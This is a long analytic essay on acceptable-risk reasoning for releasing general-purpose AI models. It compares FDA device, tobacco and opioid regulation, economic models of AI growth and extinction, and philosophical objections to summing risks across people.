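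People can badly misjudge how much a product benefits them. In a 2025 study by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced developers carried out 246 programming tasks on software they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Measurements of benefit can also go out of date quickly. Models have improved so much since the study that the slowdown is poor evidence about current tools.

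Each of these studies estimates one *b* in the formula, for one group of people and one version of a tool. The Nairobi result might extend to similar clinics with similar supervision, but it does not extend to someone asking a chatbot about chest pain at home. The customer-support result is irrelevant to both. Adding the results together would also require knowing how often people use a model in each way.

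One shortcut is to use a company's revenue as a measure of benefit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that maritime regulators did this to work out how much benefit society needs in return for one expected death. They based this ratio on aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and estimated the benefits of flying from airlines' revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. Revenue can also overstate benefit, since a fraudster's subscription counts the same as a teacher's.

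They also note that deciding which benefits count raises the same questions as deciding which harms count. A regulator that ignores indirect harms, such as job losses, would be inconsistent if it counted indirect benefits, such as a cure that someone might discover in ten years. Companies that say a model's benefits justify its release do not always use the same cutoff for harms and benefits.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sorts the benefits of publishing a model's weights into four categories: outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and spreading power beyond a few countries and companies. The value of wider adoption might be estimated in money, but it is hard to see how anyone would measure a wider spread of power in the same units as deaths from an attack.

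In *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tries to quantify the harms and benefits of releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guesses that releasing them would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly because of a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. At $1 million to $10 million per life, that is a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large.

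Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits probably outweigh the harms, because open models help outside researchers study safety and raise public awareness of AI's dangers, which could reduce the risk of AI takeover. He expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 per cent of people, or about 1.6 billion. Reducing that toll by less than a hundredth of one per cent would save 100,000 lives. The reduction in takeover risk is thus the largest term in his sum but has the least evidence behind it, and a tiny change in it determines the result. One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of the largest open models and mostly worked with smaller ones. Greenblatt declined to campaign for such releases, calling them "a large tax in blood" in return for an uncertain benefit.

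### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones avoids the long list of uses by treating all the benefits of AI as economic growth and all its risks as human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines a society choosing how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. The society should continue until

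v(c*) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, when consumption is at its best level, *c\**. Jones defines v(c) as u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where *u* is the utility, or well-being, a person gets from consumption and *u′* is the extra utility from consuming slightly more. For the United States, he puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6.

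Running the AI for another year raises consumption by g, the growth rate, but brings an expected loss of δ × v, where δ is the annual risk of extinction and v is the value of life. The society should therefore run the AI only while v is below g/δ. Suppose growth is 10 per cent a year and v starts at 6. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, so the society should start. As people grow richer, v rises because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. The society should stop when v reaches 10. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5 and the society should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the point.

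How long the society should continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents with γ. When γ is 1, v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so people have to become about 55 times richer before v goes from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It then reaches 10 when people are 57 per cent richer, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

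Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single risk when society adopts AI, and also allows AI to save lives. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that the society should accept. In the columns marked "longer lives", AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
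|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The AI in the first column is the same in every row, but the acceptable risk ranges from 1.9 to 35 per cent. Even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk when γ is 2 or 3, because well-being then has an upper limit. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more, because Jones is then comparing the lives that could be lost with the lives that would be extended.

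Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not extend life, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. If AI does extend life, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because many future generations would live longer too.

So even a regulator that knew exactly what AI would do could not determine an acceptable risk without deciding what consumption and longer life are worth. FDA had the same problem with the Maestro implant and surveyed patients about it. Jones's model also covers AI as a whole, so a developer deciding whether to release one AI model would need to know how much growth and risk that release adds. Jones's model further assumes that everyone shares equally in the growth and the risk.

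Jones acknowledges that his model also omits the possibility that it may be better to wait while researchers make AI safer. He also acknowledges that it treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, whereas many people think risking extinction is worse.

Later work has mostly explored these assumptions. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that with realistic risk aversion, the cautious result fails only if well-being has no upper limit. Even then, the decision-maker in their model would pay a very large amount to reduce the risk. Jones's own figures also imply a high willingness to pay. He values a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of average consumption. His *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025)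 lists a later paper of his on how much society should spend to reduce the risk.

Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's model and looked at whether to pause AI. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and the corrected version favoured a pause in some cases. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

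### The cost of delay

Waiting for more evidence also delays benefits, as it does for patients who could be helped by a device that FDA is still reviewing. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the harm from delay could be enormous for AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might cure diseases and prevent ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

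In his simplest calculation, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone would therefore increase life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the size of the medical gain, and would fall to 33 per cent if people could expect 60 years instead of 1,400.

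Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. Waiting usually makes sense if the initial risk is high, but in most of his cases the best delay is less than ten years. Launching earlier is better if safety research progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little, and a short wait is enough if it progresses very quickly. He favours moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

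These results count only people already alive. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work gave a very different answer when it also counted future generations, since even a very long delay could then be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. The calculation also has the feature that Jones acknowledged in his model. By this calculation, a plan certain to kill 96 per cent of people would be worthwhile if the other 4 per cent lived for 1,400 years, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept.

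In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic said the calculation assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems and was almost irrelevant to policy. Bostrom replied that he was not endorsing the whole perspective, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. That seems a fair defence of the paper, though it means the 97 per cent figure is unsuitable as an acceptability criterion.

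Delaying a single release usually costs much less, because people can keep using older models in the meantime. We can include this cost in the earlier example of the imaginary model. Suppose people would use the model a million times a day, with one use in a million helping with an attack. Each day of delay loses up to $1 million in net benefit, so a 30-day delay for more testing costs up to $30 million. If the testing lets the developer halve the number of attacks, it saves $500,000 a day after release, which makes up for the delay within 60 days. If three uses in a million would have helped with an attack, the delay costs nothing, because the model would have done more harm than good each day.

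## Risk to people who do not benefit or consent

The formula for net benefit adds up gains and harms without recording who gets which. Suppose a model saves a million office workers one minute each and helps a thief empty one stranger's bank account. The total could easily be positive, and the stranger's loss would count the same as a loss the office workers had agreed to accept.

Device regulators rarely have to weigh risks to people who do not benefit or consent, because the patient who bears an implant's risk also hopes to benefit from it. She can also refuse the operation if FDA has accepted more risk than she would.

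Suppose a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers, and the hospital has to cancel a woman's heart operation. She had no chance to refuse this risk, and she would have faced it even if she had never used the model. She may have benefited from the same model, perhaps because her doctor uses it to write letters, but she never agreed to accept the risk in return.

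### Starr's comparison of voluntary and involuntary risks

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much consent affects the risks people accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he assumed that society reaches acceptable balances of benefit and risk by trial and error, so he inferred what people accept from accident records. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks, such as skiing, roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also concluded that the acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

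These numbers would make it easy for a regulator to set limits on risk to bystanders. Under them, if patients would accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death from an implant, a bystander who gained as much should accept a risk of one in ten million, and a bystander who gained nothing should accept none.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and got different results. Starr had based the cube rule partly on miners, whose wages rose with the danger of their work. Because miners would earn something even for safe work, Otway and Cohen subtracted a basic wage of $2 an hour and found that the extra pay rose roughly in proportion to the risk. For other voluntary activities, the acceptable risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit instead of the cube.

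Starr's curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so their position on the graph was arbitrary. Without them, the acceptable risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit. The voluntary and involuntary curves also crossed, so no fixed ratio of 1,000 separated them. The result depended heavily on how he measured benefit. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but Otway and Cohen showed that a different method gave about $100. They still thought that personal control affects what risks people accept, and noted that Starr had carefully qualified his results.

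Psychologists then asked people about risk directly. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that people do seem to tolerate more risk from activities they consider highly beneficial. But their answers also depend on whether a risk is familiar, controllable, well understood, fairly shared or likely to kill many people at once. People considered the current risks of most activities too high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's idea that society had already found the right balance.

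Even the link between an activity's benefit and the risk people will accept from it may not be stable. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated a 1978 survey by asking 75 Americans to judge 30 activities and technologies. The original survey had found a modest correlation between benefit and accepted risk. The new one found none, although its sample was small. Involuntary risks, however, contributed more to people's sense of dread than they had in 1978.

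The respondents also rated how voluntary each risk was, from 1 for fully voluntary to 7 for fully involuntary. Starr had classed motor vehicles and commercial aviation as involuntary risks, but the respondents rated them 3.0 and 2.9, on the voluntary side of the scale. Consent seems to matter a great deal to people, but nobody has found a number by which a regulator could divide the acceptable risk for a patient to get the acceptable risk for a bystander.

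### Hansson's objection to adding across people

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects to adding up everyone's benefits and risks, because a large enough gain for one person can then justify any harm to another. For example, a polluting factory might make a whole country richer while people living nearby bear all the health risk and get little of the money. The total would favour the factory, and Hansson thinks most people would find that implausible.

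Hansson gives a starker example, in which gas is leaking inside a chemical plant. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Sending the repairman would result in fewer expected deaths, 0.9 rather than ten. Hansson argues that a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one person.

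Hansson's *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004) observes that medicine and risk analysis follow different rules. Ethical reviews of clinical trials generally ask whether each participant's risk is outweighed by benefits to that same participant, whereas risk analysts add up risks and benefits across people. Hansson thinks this difference grew out of tradition and social relations, and that nobody deliberately justified it.

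Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks when it can be overridden. He tries five rules, each meant to fix a problem with the previous one.

| Rule | Others may expose a person to a risk only if | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The risk brings a greater benefit to somebody | One person's gain can justify another's injury |
| 2 | The risk brings her a greater benefit | She could stop strangers from driving in her town |
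| 3 | Rule 2 is met, or several people face the same risk in a system that benefits her overall | People could exchange only identical risks |
| 4 | The risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | A lower class could do all the dangerous work for a tiny gain |
| 5 | That system is also equitable | Somebody still has to specify what is equitable |

Hansson adopts the fifth rule as a preliminary proposal. He does not require everyone's actual consent, because then any person could veto any activity and society would come to a standstill. So the third premise of the device argument is too strict as a general rule, because regulators who required everyone at risk to benefit and consent would have to ban cars as well as AI models.

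The fifth rule does not require the heart patient to approve each new model, but she must be better off in a society that releases such models and get a fair share of the advantages. Someone in a country with badly protected hospitals and little access to AI might meet neither condition. The rule also seems to favour removing the help with malware where a developer can do so at little expense. The patient gains nothing from a stranger's freedom to attack hospitals, whereas drivers put up with each other's driving because they want to drive too.

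### The utilitarian reply

Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on total well-being, can reply that the people in the larger group are individuals too. If the manager spares the repairman, about nine more people will probably die, and each of them had as much right to live as he did. Hansson himself gives an example that supports adding up risks across people. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, about 100 more people will actually die each year if belts are optional.

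Utilitarians can also explain at what point a risk becomes acceptable, which theories based on rights do not specify. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that most people would condemn driving with a one-in-ten chance of hitting a pedestrian but accept a chance of one in a billion. A utilitarian can say that the acceptable level between the two depends on the purpose of the journey, so an ambulance driver may take more risk than someone out for fun. Utilitarians can support compensation too, since losing $1,000 usually hurts a poor victim more than paying it hurts a rich company.

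The reply works best for harms that happen often. Over thousands of road accidents, chance evens out, and the policy with fewer expected deaths almost certainly has fewer actual ones. Hansson argues that this reasoning fails for unique or very rare events, and that no number of similar decisions could even out a catastrophe such as nuclear war. A utilitarian could answer that a smaller chance of disaster is still better than a larger one, even in a one-time choice. That seems right, but it is a weaker argument than a promise that fewer people will die.

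For general-purpose models, adding up benefits and harms across people is therefore easier to defend for fraud than for an engineered pandemic, because fraud is common and money can partly repair the harm.

### What people accept and what they ought to accept

Accident records and surveys cannot determine which risks people should accept. A family may live beside a polluting factory because it cannot afford to move, but it would still appear in Starr's data as accepting the risk.

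van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, apply this distinction to robots that go on learning after they enter use. They expect such robots sometimes to act against human values whatever their designers do, and ask when the remaining risk is acceptable. Drawing on the philosopher Behnam Taebi, they argue that acceptance by an organisation, a market or even a majority does not make a risk ethically acceptable, because the people affected may lack information or realistic alternatives.

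They set three conditions for accepting residual risk. First, the risk must be limited, which depends on its probability and severity, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm is reversible. A fairly frequent failure might be acceptable if people can easily repair the damage, but a low probability is not enough to make a catastrophic failure acceptable. Second, the risk must be justified in light of who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation. Third, the judgement must be open to change. For example, playground equipment that was once safe may burn children as summers get hotter.

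The second condition matters most for bystanders. A company could show that millions of people happily use its model, but those users are accepting a risk on behalf of others. Patient preference studies avoid this problem because participants say what risks they would take for themselves.

The conditions include no limit on how much risk is acceptable, and the proposed process may not suit general-purpose models. Experts would assess a robot for each context of use and introduce it gradually, first in places such as hospitals and museums, where they can identify the people affected. A developer that offers a chatbot to the public has skipped those stages. Van Lier and colleagues leave systems based on language models to future work.

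### The tobacco standard

US tobacco law already requires FDA to consider people who do not use a product. Under a 2009 act, a company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must show that doing so would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In judging this, FDA must consider the whole population, including how likely existing users are to quit and how likely other people are to start.

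FDA's *Flavored Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems (ENDS) Premarket Applications* (draft guidance, March 2026) describes how the agency weighs the main benefit of e-cigarettes, adult smokers switching completely from cigarettes or smoking far fewer, against the main risk, young people starting to vape. The greater the risk, the more benefit the company has to show. Because flavours attract young people, a flavoured product has to help smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured one does, and the burden is especially high for fruit and sweet flavours. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld FDA's use of this comparison.

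Two months after the draft, FDA (2026) authorised four e-cigarette products from Glas, a small Los Angeles company. They included the first in flavours other than tobacco and menthol: mango and blueberry, sold as Gold and Sapphire. According to ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026), FDA's six-page memo cites a three-month study in which smokers who tried Glas products were much more likely to switch completely from cigarettes. But the results for mango and blueberry did not differ significantly from those for a tobacco-flavoured e-cigarette. The memo omits the number of smokers in the study, so readers cannot tell whether it was large enough to detect a useful difference.

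There was good evidence that e-cigarettes in general help people quit. *FDA's Flavored e-Cigarette Approval*, from the AAFP, cites a meta-analysis in which smokers who used them were 1.77 times as likely to stop smoking as those who had traditional treatment. That supports authorising an e-cigarette, but it does not show that smokers need a mango-flavoured one to quit.

The American Lung Association reports that 1.6 million American middle and high school students, or 5.9 per cent, used e-cigarettes in 2024. Almost 88 per cent of them used flavoured products, and fruit was the most popular flavour.

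FDA resolved the conflict by relying on technology that locks the device to age-verified users. According to Clearing the Air's *FDA authorises JUUL2 as second vape with age-gating technology* (2026), a Glas user has to verify their age with government identification and pair the device with a phone, which runs random biometric checks. FDA expected this to prevent young people from using the product, and concluded that the flavours "did not have to demonstrate added adult benefit".

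The reasoning is consistent if the lock works, because a flavour with no extra benefit is acceptable if it also brings no extra risk. But the decision depends on a forecast about the lock, and a teenager may get round it with an older brother's help. Scientific American's *Anti-nicotine advocates and lawmakers criticize the FDA's decision to approve flavored vapes* quotes the Truth Initiative, a campaign group, calling the FDA's measures a "key test case". *Juul gets OK to sell updated vaping device with age-gating technology* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the decision followed months of appeals to President Trump from the vaping industry, so politics may also have played a part.

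In August, FDA authorised Juul's new device in tobacco and menthol flavours only. The lock on this device is optional. After six weeks, 28 to 49 per cent of people using the menthol version had stopped smoking cigarettes, compared with 20 to 35 per cent of those using the tobacco version. This time FDA concluded that the benefit to adult smokers outweighed the menthol version's risks, including its appeal to young people.

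The tobacco standard counts harm to outsiders, but it does not protect each of them in the way Hansson wants. If enough smokers quit, their gain can outweigh the harm to a teenager who becomes addicted. Most of the outsiders in these decisions are future users who, unlike the heart patient, choose to use the product, however poorly they understand the risk.

### The proposal to count opioid diversion

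Prescription opioids can harm people who were never prescribed them. A patient may take three pills after an operation and leave the rest in a cupboard, where a teenager finds them. Regulators call it diversion when a legal drug reaches someone without a prescription. If FDA weighed only the patient's pain relief against the patient's side effects, it would not count the harm to the teenager.

FDA asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, to study the problem. Their 2017 report, *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic*, recommended that FDA consider how people actually use opioids, including through diversion and misuse. FDA would count effects on patients' households and communities, such as crime and unemployment, and consider whether people might move on to heroin, catch infections from injecting, or switch between legal and illegal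 drugs. The report recommended this approach for opioids already on sale as well as new ones.

FDA had already taken a step in this direction in June 2017, a month before the report came out, when it asked the drug company Endo to stop selling Opana ER, a long-acting opioid. Endo had reformulated the pills to make them harder to crush and snort, but many people who misused them began injecting them instead, and an HIV outbreak followed in Indiana. FDA decided that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, and Endo withdrew it.

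In 2019 FDA published draft guidance on weighing the benefits and risks of opioid painkillers. FDA said it would consider misuse, addiction, overdose and accidental exposure, both in patients and in other people. The draft adopted the proposal's central idea, but it focused on health and did not quantify the wider social effects.

Opana ER also shows why counting misuse is difficult. The reformulation was a safeguard against snorting, but it appears to have encouraged a more dangerous kind of misuse. An estimate of the new pill's benefit based on how many people would stop snorting it would have been badly wrong.

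### What these rules would need for general-purpose models

Neither rule was written for AI, so the requirements that follow are this reference's own inference from how the rules work.

A regulator would first need data on the people exposed. FDA can estimate how many teenagers vape because the government surveys them every year, and FDA's *CTP Newsroom* lists new data from the eighth wave of a long-running study of tobacco use. The annual survey works partly because teenagers know whether they vape, whereas fraud victims usually cannot tell whether a model helped the thief, or which one. A regulator would therefore have to combine surveys of victims with police investigations and developers' records. Those records would not cover people who run a published model on their own computers.

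Even good data might not reveal the effect. Hansson gives a rule of thumb that studies of disease can reliably detect a relative increase in risk only if it is about 10 per cent or more. If the same were true of fraud, and a new model raised the share of people defrauded each year from 10 to 10.5 per cent, researchers would probably miss the increase. In a country of 100 million adults, it would mean 500,000 more victims a year. It would also be hard to find a comparison group, because criminals can use the model against anyone.

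To follow the Glas decision, the regulator would need some way to tell safe users from dangerous ones. An age check works because the legally relevant fact appears on an identity card, but no card shows whether someone asking about a software flaw plans to repair it. The opioid proposal suggests that the regulator would also need to find out what people do when a safeguard stops them, since they may turn to another model or another kind of attack.

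Victims would also need a way to get compensation for the system to be equitable in Hansson's sense. Juul has paid roughly $3 billion to settle government and private lawsuits over teenage use of its products, but those claimants knew which company to sue. A fund paid for by all large developers would do little for people who are killed, but it might help surviving victims who do not know which company to sue.

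Very rare catastrophes are the hardest case. Teenage vaping and opioid overdoses are common enough for officials to count them and change a decision that turns out badly. Suppose an AI model creates a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, but there is a 99 per cent chance that ten years of monitoring would record no such attack. A regulator would have to decide before seeing any victims, relying on tests, models of how an attack might happen and expert judgement.

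Slovic and colleagues describe proposals to give large disasters extra weight by counting an accident that kills *N* people as *N*ᵃ deaths, with *a* greater than one. If *a* were 1.2, the attack in this example would count as about 16,000 expected deaths a year instead of 1,000. But somebody has to choose *a*, and Slovic and colleagues doubt that any formula based only on the number of deaths could capture how much an accident matters to society. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody immediately, yet it transformed the nuclear industry, partly because people took it as a warning of worse to come.

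A regulator could instead set a separate limit on catastrophic risk that no amount of ordinary benefit can raise. A developer could not then use benefits such as homework help to justify the risk of a pandemic. This fits the view of van Lier and colleagues that a low probability does not excuse a catastrophe. But it would abandon the central idea of the device argument for these risks, because the regulator would no longer weigh them against the benefit.

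## Whether errors in a risk judgement can be found and corrected

Any rule for accepting risk, including a fixed limit on catastrophes, relies on an estimate that may be wrong. The fourth premise of the device argument is that the estimates of benefit and risk are good enough to compare, and that people can find and correct errors in them. FDA's record with devices gives this premise some support, but that record includes one error that lasted more than twenty years.

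### Devices cleared by comparison

FDA makes no separate benefit-risk determination for most devices it reviews before sale. They go through the 510(k) route, in which FDA decides only whether a device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the company must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety.

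The 510(k) comparisons lead back to devices that were on sale before a 1976 law, and nobody ever systematically assessed those devices, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). Comparing a new device with its predicate therefore doesn't show that anybody has weighed the predicate's benefits against its risks. FDA had commissioned the report as part of an effort to reform the 510(k) process. The Institute's committee concluded that, with some exceptions, the process is not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it.

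The committee complained that the available data were too poor to support confident conclusions about whether the devices were safe. It did not think that they were generally dangerous, saw no public health crisis, and thought that long use gave some confidence in the older ones. The poor data are still a serious problem for the fourth premise, because nobody can correct the mistake of clearing an unsafe device without being able to tell it from a safe one.

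The ASR XL was a hip implant in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its predicates back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 different cup components. FDA cleared the implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. That September, Australia's joint registry, which tracks hip replacements and repeat operations, reported that surgeons were replacing it unusually often. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the share replaced within five years at about 13 per cent, more than four times the figure for all hip implants. The manufacturer, DePuy, withdrew the implant from Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and from the rest of the world in 2010.

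Congress had always intended high-risk devices like this implant to go through premarket approval. A temporary exception let them use the 510(k) route instead, and at the end of 2012 it still covered 19 types of device. RAPS quotes the researchers as saying that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since it was evident in the Australian registry after nine months. The registries revealed the error, but patients who already had the implant could have it removed only by another operation.

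*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how small changes can accumulate over repeated clearances. Suppose each of 20 successive devices was 5 per cent riskier than the one before, a difference that most studies would miss. The last would be more than two and a half times as risky as the original, even though each device had seemed acceptable when compared with its predecessor.

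Outsiders also struggle to check the comparisons. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes, each of which had led to more than 100 later devices. Two predated the 1976 law, and FDA's database had no summary for six. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results and included no clinical data. Unpublished evidence may exist, but other researchers cannot check it for errors.

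Recalls give a rough idea of which comparisons between new and earlier devices go wrong. FDA calls a recall Class I when there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices whose predicates (the earlier devices they were compared with) had Class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have one too. A company may use a recalled device as a predicate unless FDA or a court has forced it off the market.

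A predicate's age seems to matter much less than whether it was recalled. *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, a study of 35,176 devices, linked recalled predicates to later recalls, and found slightly fewer recalls among devices whose newest predicate was older. This may be because doctors have had longer to discover an older device's faults.

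Recalls also don't show that full review is safer. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices. Devices with premarket approval are generally riskier, so the gap is probably due more to the devices than to the quality of the reviews.

FDA told the Institute of Medicine that it would keep the 510(k) route and improve it. In 2016 it began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements. In 2018 it proposed steering companies towards predicates less than ten years old, which looks like the wrong target given the findings on age. Since 2019, makers of some well-understood devices have been able to meet FDA performance standards instead of comparing their devices directly with a predicate. Draft guidance from 2023 addresses the problem more directly by advising companies to avoid predicates with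 unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. This should stop some known errors from spreading, but it can't help with errors that haven't been noticed.

### Power morcellators

Fibroids are non-cancerous growths in the womb. Surgeons can remove them, or the whole womb, through a small cut if they first slice up the tissue with a power morcellator, a tube with a spinning blade. Patients recover faster than after open surgery and get fewer infections. But a few growths that look like fibroids are sarcomas, aggressive cancers that no test reliably detects before the operation. A morcellator can scatter the cancer through the abdomen.

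FDA cleared 25 submissions for power morcellators between 1991 and 2014, all through the 510(k) route, according to GAO's *Cancer Risk Led FDA to Warn Against Certain Uses of Power Morcellators* (2017), a report by the US Congress's audit office. FDA reviewed performance data for 11 of them, on, for example, blade wear and electrical safety. It knew from the start that morcellators could spread tissue, but believed the risk of hidden cancer was low. Published estimates ranged from about 1 in 1,000 women to 1 in 10,000. Twelve of the labels recommended using a bag if the tissue might be cancerous, but this advice did not help surgeons who did not suspect cancer.

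There were some warnings. GAO found 30 articles from before 2013 that mentioned the risk of spreading tissue or the need to remove every fragment, though most were case studies or limited in scope. In 2012, researchers who had reviewed 1,091 operations at one hospital reported a rate of hidden sarcoma nine times the 1 in 10,000 that doctors were quoting to patients. Yet FDA did not receive its first report of cancer that had spread until December 2013, around the time the news media began covering one patient's case.

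Hospitals have to report serious injuries that a device may have caused. But health care providers told GAO that doctors probably would not have thought to report these cases, because the morcellator had worked as intended. A single hospital could also have missed the pattern. If one woman in 350 had a hidden sarcoma, a hospital that operated on 500 women would have about a one-in-four chance of seeing none.

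The error took 22 years to come to FDA's attention, but once the reports arrived, FDA acted within months. In April 2014 it estimated from nine studies that about 1 in 350 women having fibroid surgery had a hidden sarcoma, and it discouraged the use of morcellators for fibroids. In November, less than a year after the reports arrived, it recommended a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, and said surgeons should not use morcellators to remove suspected fibroids from women around or past menopause.

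One professional society disputed the estimate, arguing that FDA's search terms had left out relevant studies and that the true figure was between 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 2,000. FDA (2017) published a new review of 23 studies that December. The Cancer Letter (2017) reports that on the same day another federal agency published Hartmann, Fonnesbeck and Surawicz's *Management of Uterine Fibroids* (2017), a review with lower figures. The argument has continued, and Condriuc, Mogos and colleagues (2026) find in *Pretreatment Assessment of Occult Uterine Sarcoma Risk Before Uterus-Preserving Treatment* that published estimates still differ by more than a factor of ten.

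| Estimate | Cancer counted | Women affected |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted before 2014 | Uterine sarcoma | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| FDA, 2014 | Uterine sarcoma | 1 in 350 |
| FDA, 2017 | Uterine sarcoma | 1 in 225 to 1 in 580 |
| FDA, 2017 | Leiomyosarcoma only | 1 in 495 to 1 in 1,100 |
| Hartmann and colleagues, 2017 | Leiomyosarcoma only | 1 in 770 to under 1 in 10,000 |
| Pooled studies in Condriuc and colleagues | Leiomyosarcoma only | 1 in 2,000 |
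| The same, prospective studies only | Leiomyosarcoma only | 1 in 8,300 |

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different cancers. Leiomyosarcoma is only one type of uterine sarcoma, so its rate must be lower than the rate for all types, and FDA's range for it overlaps with that of Hartmann and colleagues. The studies also covered different women. Older women have a higher risk, and a hospital that examines patients carefully before surgery will have fewer unexpected sarcomas. Hartmann and colleagues call data on rare events "volatile".

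They also estimated that, among women who turned out to have leiomyosarcoma, about 30 per cent would be alive five years after power morcellation, compared with 60 per cent if the surgeon removed the womb intact. The uncertainty ranges are very wide, at 13 to 61 per cent for morcellation and 24 to 98 per cent for intact removal.

Before researchers agreed, FDA (2020) recommended using a morcellator only in suitable patients and only inside a containment system, a bag that holds the fragments. It now warns against morcellating fibroids in women over 50, according to FDA's *Laparoscopic Power Morcellators*. The warning seems reasonable even if the lower estimates are right for younger women, because the rate of hidden sarcoma approached 2 to 3 per cent in women over 60. But the support for the bags comes mainly from laboratory tests. When FDA allowed the first one onto the market in 2016, it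 made the manufacturer warn that nobody had clinically proven that the bag reduced the risk of spreading cancer.

Professional societies had feared that the 2014 warning would push women into open surgery, which has its own dangers. GAO cites a study in which morcellator use fell from 13.5 per cent to under 3 per cent of minimally invasive hysterectomies, with no increase in complications from open surgery.

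### Errors in the manufacturer's own method

Long before FDA sees a device, the manufacturer may have used a risk matrix to decide which risks to accept. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, because it doesn't distinguish between values within the same band of probability or severity.

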